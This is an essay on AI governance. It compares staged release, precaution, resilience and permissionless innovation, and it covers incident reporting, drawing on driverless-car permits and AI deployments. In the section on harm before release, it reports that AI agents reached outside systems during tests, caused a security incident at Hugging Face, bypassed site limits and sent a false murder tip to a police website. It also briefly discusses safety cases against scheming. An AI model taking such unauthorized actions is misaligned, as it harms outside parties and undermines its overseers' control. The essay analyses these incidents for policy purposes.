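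Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company argues that the danger was small, because weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, though government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were very strong. If Anthropic is right, customers lost the model for almost three weeks while anyone who wanted to find those flaws could use another model. A developer can easily withdraw a model that it hosts, but this doesn't remove abilities that rival models share.

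Project Glasswing also left most people out. A company that selects its first users for their trustworthiness also decides whose systems get protection first. A hospital that wasn't a partner could benefit from a browser maker's fix by installing the update, but it could not use Mythos to search its own software. After the general release, the weaker model still answered most of biologists' questions. When the government let Mythos 5 return in late June, the model went first to a set of US organisations, while foreign partners waited.

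### Permits for driverless cars

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decided for themselves when to widen access, whereas regulators decide this for driverless cars in California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering the cars for public use. The Public Utilities Commission controls whether companies may carry paying passengers. Companies testing cars must report collisions within ten days.

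In August 2023 the commission allowed two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

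Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, so a tester could easily have overlooked the case where someone is under the car. Cruise later corrected the software in 950 cars. The permits kept the fleet small, which limited how often such an accident could happen, and gave the DMV a quick way to prevent another. But the DMV did not suspend Cruise's driverless permits until 24 October. It said Cruise had at first not disclosed the dragging. A regulator that relies on a company's account of an accident may leave the cars on the road longer than it would with all the facts.

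Waymo continued to expand, and by September 2025 its cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. According to the company's own comparison, they had roughly 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same roads. This is strong evidence about injuries but weaker evidence about deaths, which are much rarer. In 2016 the research organisation RAND calculated that driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Most of Waymo's miles were in cities with little or no snow, so the record provides less evidence of how safely its cars would drive in a Chicago winter.

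### Starting small

The insurer in the earlier examples could use the same approach for medical questions. Suppose its chatbot would give dangerous advice to one customer in 5,000. If the insurer opened the service to all 100,000 customers at once, about 20 would get such advice. If it began with 1,000 customers, the chance that at least one would get dangerous advice would be 18%. If it then moved to 10,000, the chance would be 86%, and about two people would be affected. If the insurer noticed the problem and stopped, it would protect most of those 20 customers.

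Dangerous advice would take some work to notice, because the customer who gets it may not know that it is dangerous. In the early stages, the insurer could have a pharmacist read all the answers, which it could not afford to do for 100,000 customers. If nobody checks the answers, a stage limits the harm only while it lasts.

A small first stage misses most rare faults. It also can't reveal harm that depends on how many people use a system. One driverless car that stops unexpectedly is a nuisance, but several hundred can block ambulances. Similarly, a few hundred fake product reviews hardly matter, but millions could make all reviews useless.

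Early users may also behave differently from later ones. Glasswing's partners wanted to repair software, whereas the public includes people who want to break into it. The insurer could reduce this problem by choosing its first 1,000 customers at random instead of asking for volunteers. That would make them similar to its other customers, though their questions could still change later.

A company that releases a model slowly may lose business to a faster competitor, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the defector problem. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first and slowing or pausing some training and releases, though neither was stopping altogether. If the leading companies all release in stages, each loses less by waiting, but waiting helps only until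 someone else offers the same ability. Ovadya and Whittlestone think even a temporary delay can substantially reduce harm if people use the time to build defences. Project Glasswing is a good example, because repaired flaws stay repaired even after attackers get an equally capable model.

Finally, people who never agreed to take part may bear the risks of a trial. Patients in a drug trial consent to its risks, but the pedestrian in San Francisco had not consented to any risk from Cruise's cars. California requires companies testing driverless cars to have $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, which helps with compensation but doesn't give passers-by any say. Someone injured by a hacker who used a hosted model would have less chance of compensation, because it would be hard to show which model the hacker had used.

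### Harm before release

A staged release usually starts with tests inside the company, and several incidents in 2026 showed that these tests can hurt people outside it, contrary to what staging assumes. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined a security incident that OpenAI agents caused at another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation in July. That month Anthropic disclosed that its own models, including an internal research model, had gained access to outside systems during tests before release. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the access to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet.

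Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, reports that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The company says the cases it found had minimal effects. In one, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October.

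Haiku 4.5 was already on sale by then, so the false tip is not an example of harm from an unreleased model. It does show that a company can fail for weeks to notice what a model did in one of the company's own tests. Internal use is the stage with the most complete records, but people have to read those records to catch such problems.

A rule that applied only once a model had customers would not have covered the Hugging Face incident. California's scheme avoids this gap by requiring a company to get a permit before its first test drive on a public road, even with a safety driver. An equivalent rule for AI agents could apply as soon as a developer connects a model to other people's systems.

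*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This should prevent further false tips from those tests but also makes them less realistic, so the company may learn how a model treats a real police website only after customers start using the model.

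## Should governance rely on foresight or on fast correction?

Governments face a trade-off much like Anthropic's choice between safer tests and more realistic ones. They can demand more evidence before a system goes into use, or focus on noticing and repairing harm quickly. Under precaution, developers must show that a system is safe before they release it. Under resilience, governments accept that some harm will happen and try to keep it small. Under permissionless innovation, developers can release what they like, and governments rely on trial and error and existing law to deal with the harm.

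### Precaution

The case for precaution is mainly about who should lose out when nobody knows the risk. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If a regulator has to prove danger, the developer can release the model, because nobody has seen it fail. If the developer has to prove that the model fails less than once in a million uses, it first needs about 3 million tests without a failure. Precaution therefore gives the developer a reason to find out the risk, and the developer is usually best placed to do so.

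*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that the most capable general-purpose models need special rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and the abilities can spread quickly to other people. It recommends that developers assess the risks before release, have outside experts check the work, and avoid large jumps in ability from one model to the next. Depending on the result, the developer could release the model freely, release it with safeguards or keep it back. Governments might also license such models. The proposal doesn't require proof of safety, but developers would have to repeat the assessment when new information arrived.

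*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a much stricter rule for a single project to build very advanced AI. Before passing each threshold on a list, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. If they couldn't, the project would have to stop, even if the only reason was that nobody yet knew how to make such a case. But according to the paper, it may be impossible to make a watertight case for a very advanced model before training it.

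Safety cases also fit broad systems badly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the usual definition, in which a safety case covers "a given application in a given operating environment", but a general-purpose model has many applications and operating environments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that if a safety case covered only the use of a model for AI research, the developer could not let the same model run a pharmaceutical company, even if that would be profitable.

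A trial described in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) shows that little of a safety case may carry over to a customer. Google DeepMind had argued that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly working against its overseers) when Google used it internally. A company called RobotCorp tried to build on that argument, but the argument assumed Google's oversight, which a customer does not acquire with the model. RobotCorp had to design its own controls and show that they worked.

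Some developers now support precautionary limits. Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the limits OpenAI proposed in November would require developers to have safeguards in place before each step up. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), OpenAI also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so it wants conditions on progress rather than a halt.

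### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that rules which depend on knowing the risks in advance suit AI poorly. They prefer resilience, which they define, following earlier work, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". Resilience still requires people to prepare before harm happens, but mostly by changing the model's surroundings instead of the model. The pharmacist who approves the insurer's orders is a small example.

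Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting institutions such as the free press;
- building up research, transparency and technical expertise in government;
- measures such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading AI widely, through open models and competition, and having several regulators instead of one.

They expect the first three groups to help however AI develops. They admit that the last group could make a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) harder to control, and advise governments to pursue that group cautiously and be ready to change course. Part of the strategy therefore depends on a forecast of how powerful AI will become.

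The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues mainly against the alternative of nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. It estimates that the best restricted models are at most a few months ahead of what the public can use. If so, restrictions can delay wider access by only a few months, and somebody has to use that time to strengthen defences. Against biological threats, it suggests screening synthetic DNA orders and tracking hazardous materials, which would also hinder an attacker who used no AI.

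Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. For years, anyone has been free to use programs that find software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders adopted them as standard tools. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early internet was painful, with 15-year-olds able to bring down major websites, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

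Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence and explain why governments have done so little to build it. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. This neglect is a serious weakness in practice, because a government that rejects precaution in favour of resilience and then doesn't fund resilience is left without either defence.

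### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking permission first. He makes an exception when someone can show convincingly that an invention will do serious harm. In other cases, he argues, society learns what is dangerous by trying things, and courts can apply existing law on fraud, negligence and defective products.

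The argument is strongest on benefits, which are as hard to foresee as harms. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. A safety assessment at the time could have identified the criminal uses but would have struggled to predict the commercial ones. And if a regulator wrongly blocks a product, the people the product would have helped usually never find out.

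Encryption is a favourable example, whereas lead in petrol did harm for decades before governments removed it. Existing law works well when victims know they have been harmed, can prove who did it and can recover their losses, but if a sepsis alarm misses a patient, that patient may not know the alarm existed.

### From detection to repair

Resilience and permissionless innovation both depend on people detecting faults, reporting them to those who can act, diagnosing the cause, correcting it, and confirming that the correction worked. A delay at any step usually delays everything after it.

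Suppose a fault affects 1 in 200,000 messages. At the illustrative volume of a billion messages a day, that is 5,000 cases daily. The total will be 15,000 if the developer fixes the fault in three days and 300,000 if the fix takes sixty.

Three days is a demanding target. If the developer checks 100,000 random messages a day with a grading program that never misses the fault, it needs six days for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. If the program also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless messages, staff will get ten false alarms a day and one real case every two days. Users may complain sooner, but only if they can recognise the fault.

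In real cases, delays have come at different steps. Requests to Claude were misrouted for 24 days before complaints rose sharply, and Anthropic then took 12 days to extend its fix to two of the three platforms. The Philadelphia police took 81 days to learn of the false murder tip. Correction was the slow step for Epic's first sepsis model, which many hospitals were still using four years after the Michigan test.

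Companies may also neglect the last step. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real outcomes. It adds that even leading firms often lack a system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. Such a firm can fix a fault without revising its earlier argument that the fault couldn't happen.

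### Duties to report

The law has focused on reporting. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Providers of high-risk systems must normally report an incident within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Most of the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so there are probably few such reports yet.

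California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. The law covers events such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, so GPT-4o's flattery would probably not have counted. As passed, it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach.

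Neither scheme appears to have published results so far. California's first anonymised summary is due from January 2027.

A fault that causes 5,000 cases a day would cause 75,000 in 15 days, but a developer can fix it before the deadline. Reports are most useful to people who haven't noticed the problem, such as nine other insurers using the same model.

Experts rate incident reporting highly. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures and four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination.

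| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work, across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% |

The experts' three leading measures include both foresight and correction, and two of the three come before release. The order of those three means little, because even in a random sample of 76 people, a result of 70% could be off by about ten percentage points either way, and this sample wasn't random. Only six of the experts (7.9%) worked in industry.

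The survey also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it. These are the conditions most in doubt. Uuk and colleagues measured which tools experts would want if the tools worked well, so the results provide little evidence of how often they work.

### Harms that a quick fix leaves behind

The delay calculation counts cases, so it treats a wrong opening time and a fatal dose alike. It also misses three kinds of harm.

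Fast correction cannot undo some harms. Fixing the fault on the third day prevents further cases but doesn't help anyone who died on the second. If the fault gave one person working instructions for a weapon, preventing the other 14,999 cases may make little difference.

Other harm is delayed. If bad advice about a medicine leads to kidney damage over two years, the developer may not begin looking for the fault until long after day sixty.

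Harm can also be diffuse, with each person losing too little to complain. Whittlestone and Clarke warn that stress tests can find unintended behaviour but can't identify wider damage, such as more hostile public debate, from a system that behaves as intended. In one of their examples, a police force uses AI to make communities safer, but the system raises people's reported sense of safety by driving down complaints and hiding failures. The system would look successful to anyone monitoring complaints. By the time people noticed the problem, the force might depend on the system too heavily to change it.

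### Acting on incomplete evidence

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen want regulators to act early and on a large scale, keep adapting the rules, and set thresholds for when to act that suit systems in which harm can spread. They compare early action to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before the disease has spread. The evidence is weakest at that point, so the case for strong action can decline as the evidence improves.

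Their reason is that the costs of delay often multiply, while the costs of early action usually just add up. An invented comparison shows the difference:

| | Cases in 3 days | Cases in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fault, 5,000 cases a day | 15,000 | 300,000 |
| Spreading fault, 10 cases on the first day, doubling every five days | 35 | 275,000 |

The two faults reach similar totals after sixty days, but the spreading one looks trivial at the start. A regulator that waited for 15,000 cases would act on the steady fault after three days and on the spreading one after about 39. The spreading fault's total would then roughly double in another five days.

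This is why the paper suggests acting on interim results, for example when testers report a dangerous ability before finishing their study. Suppose an extra safeguard costs $1 million, and waiting for the final report would lead to $20 million of damage if the danger is real. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance that the danger is real is above 5%. If the damage could spread to other systems and reach $1 billion, that threshold falls to 0.1%.

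The argument is sound for harm that spreads, but many recorded AI failures, including the misrouted requests and the sepsis alarms, did not multiply this way. Early action can also do harm. An extra safeguard may be a small burden, but keeping a useful medical system from patients for a year could hurt them seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the more basic objection that nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. Forecasters' estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude, so a regulator could justify either acting early or waiting.

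The paper notes that the main AI laws and frameworks can change but don't specify what information should trigger a change. It presents this as mostly an advantage, because detailed rules can't anticipate everything. But it also lets regulators put off decisions indefinitely, so a few fixed triggers for at least reviewing a rule seem worth having.

Kolt had already addressed rare, severe harms in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). A black swan is an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt's example is an attack through AI systems that control aviation, which would cause harm that no payment could compensate for. Kolt rejects strict precaution, because banning a technology also has drawbacks, and instead draws on the maximin principle, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers maximin a poor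 guide to most policy but useful when nobody can estimate the probabilities.

Maximin's result depends heavily on which worst cases people imagine. If the worst result they imagine from a ban is lost profit, maximin will nearly always support the ban. It may support release instead if they imagine a pandemic that the banned model could have helped to stop.

Kolt's more practical advice is to use several safeguards that fail for different reasons. As with rival models, a second safeguard adds little if it misses the same problems as the first. Kolt also wants regulators to test their own methods. They could pay people to find faults, vary the rewards at random, and secretly plant some faults to see how many are found. If the searchers find 40 of 100 planted faults and also find 60 real ones, there are probably about 150 real faults, 90 of them still undiscovered. This assumes that planted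 faults are as hard to find as real ones, but it would give regulators an estimate of what their monitoring misses, which incident databases can't provide.

### Matching the strategy to the system

Supporters of the three strategies disagree less about any particular system than about which systems are typical. Whether to rely on foresight or fast correction depends on whether people can undo the harm, how fast it spreads, who can notice it, and what would be lost by waiting.

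| System | What matters most | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot | Customers notice mistakes and can get their money back | Permissionless innovation |
| A general assistant on the developer's servers | Faults reach millions of people, but the developer can change the model in days | Resilience, with close monitoring |
| A hospital's sepsis alarm | Missed cases can be fatal and hard to notice, but a test on old records is cheap | Precaution, hospital by hospital |
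| An agent that controls part of a power grid | Faults may spread before anyone can respond | Precaution before connection, with manual backup |
| A downloadable model that could help make a biological weapon | Nobody can recall the weights or undo the harm | Precaution before release, and screening of DNA orders |

The harm done by waiting can change these answers. Kapoor and colleagues criticise resistance to driverless cars that are safer than human drivers. If such cars would save 100 lives a year in a city, waiting two more years for proof would mean 200 more deaths. For the downloadable model, much depends on whether an equally capable one is already public.

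One general-purpose model can belong in several rows. The insurer could let its chatbot answer refund questions immediately and correct mistakes as customers report them. For questions about medicines, it could start with a few customers and have a pharmacist check the answers. Before letting the chatbot order a drug, the insurer could require a successful trial order for it. The insurer can apply three rules because it controls what the model is connected to and who uses it. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't separate the uses this way, so it has to base its release decision on the most dangerous use.
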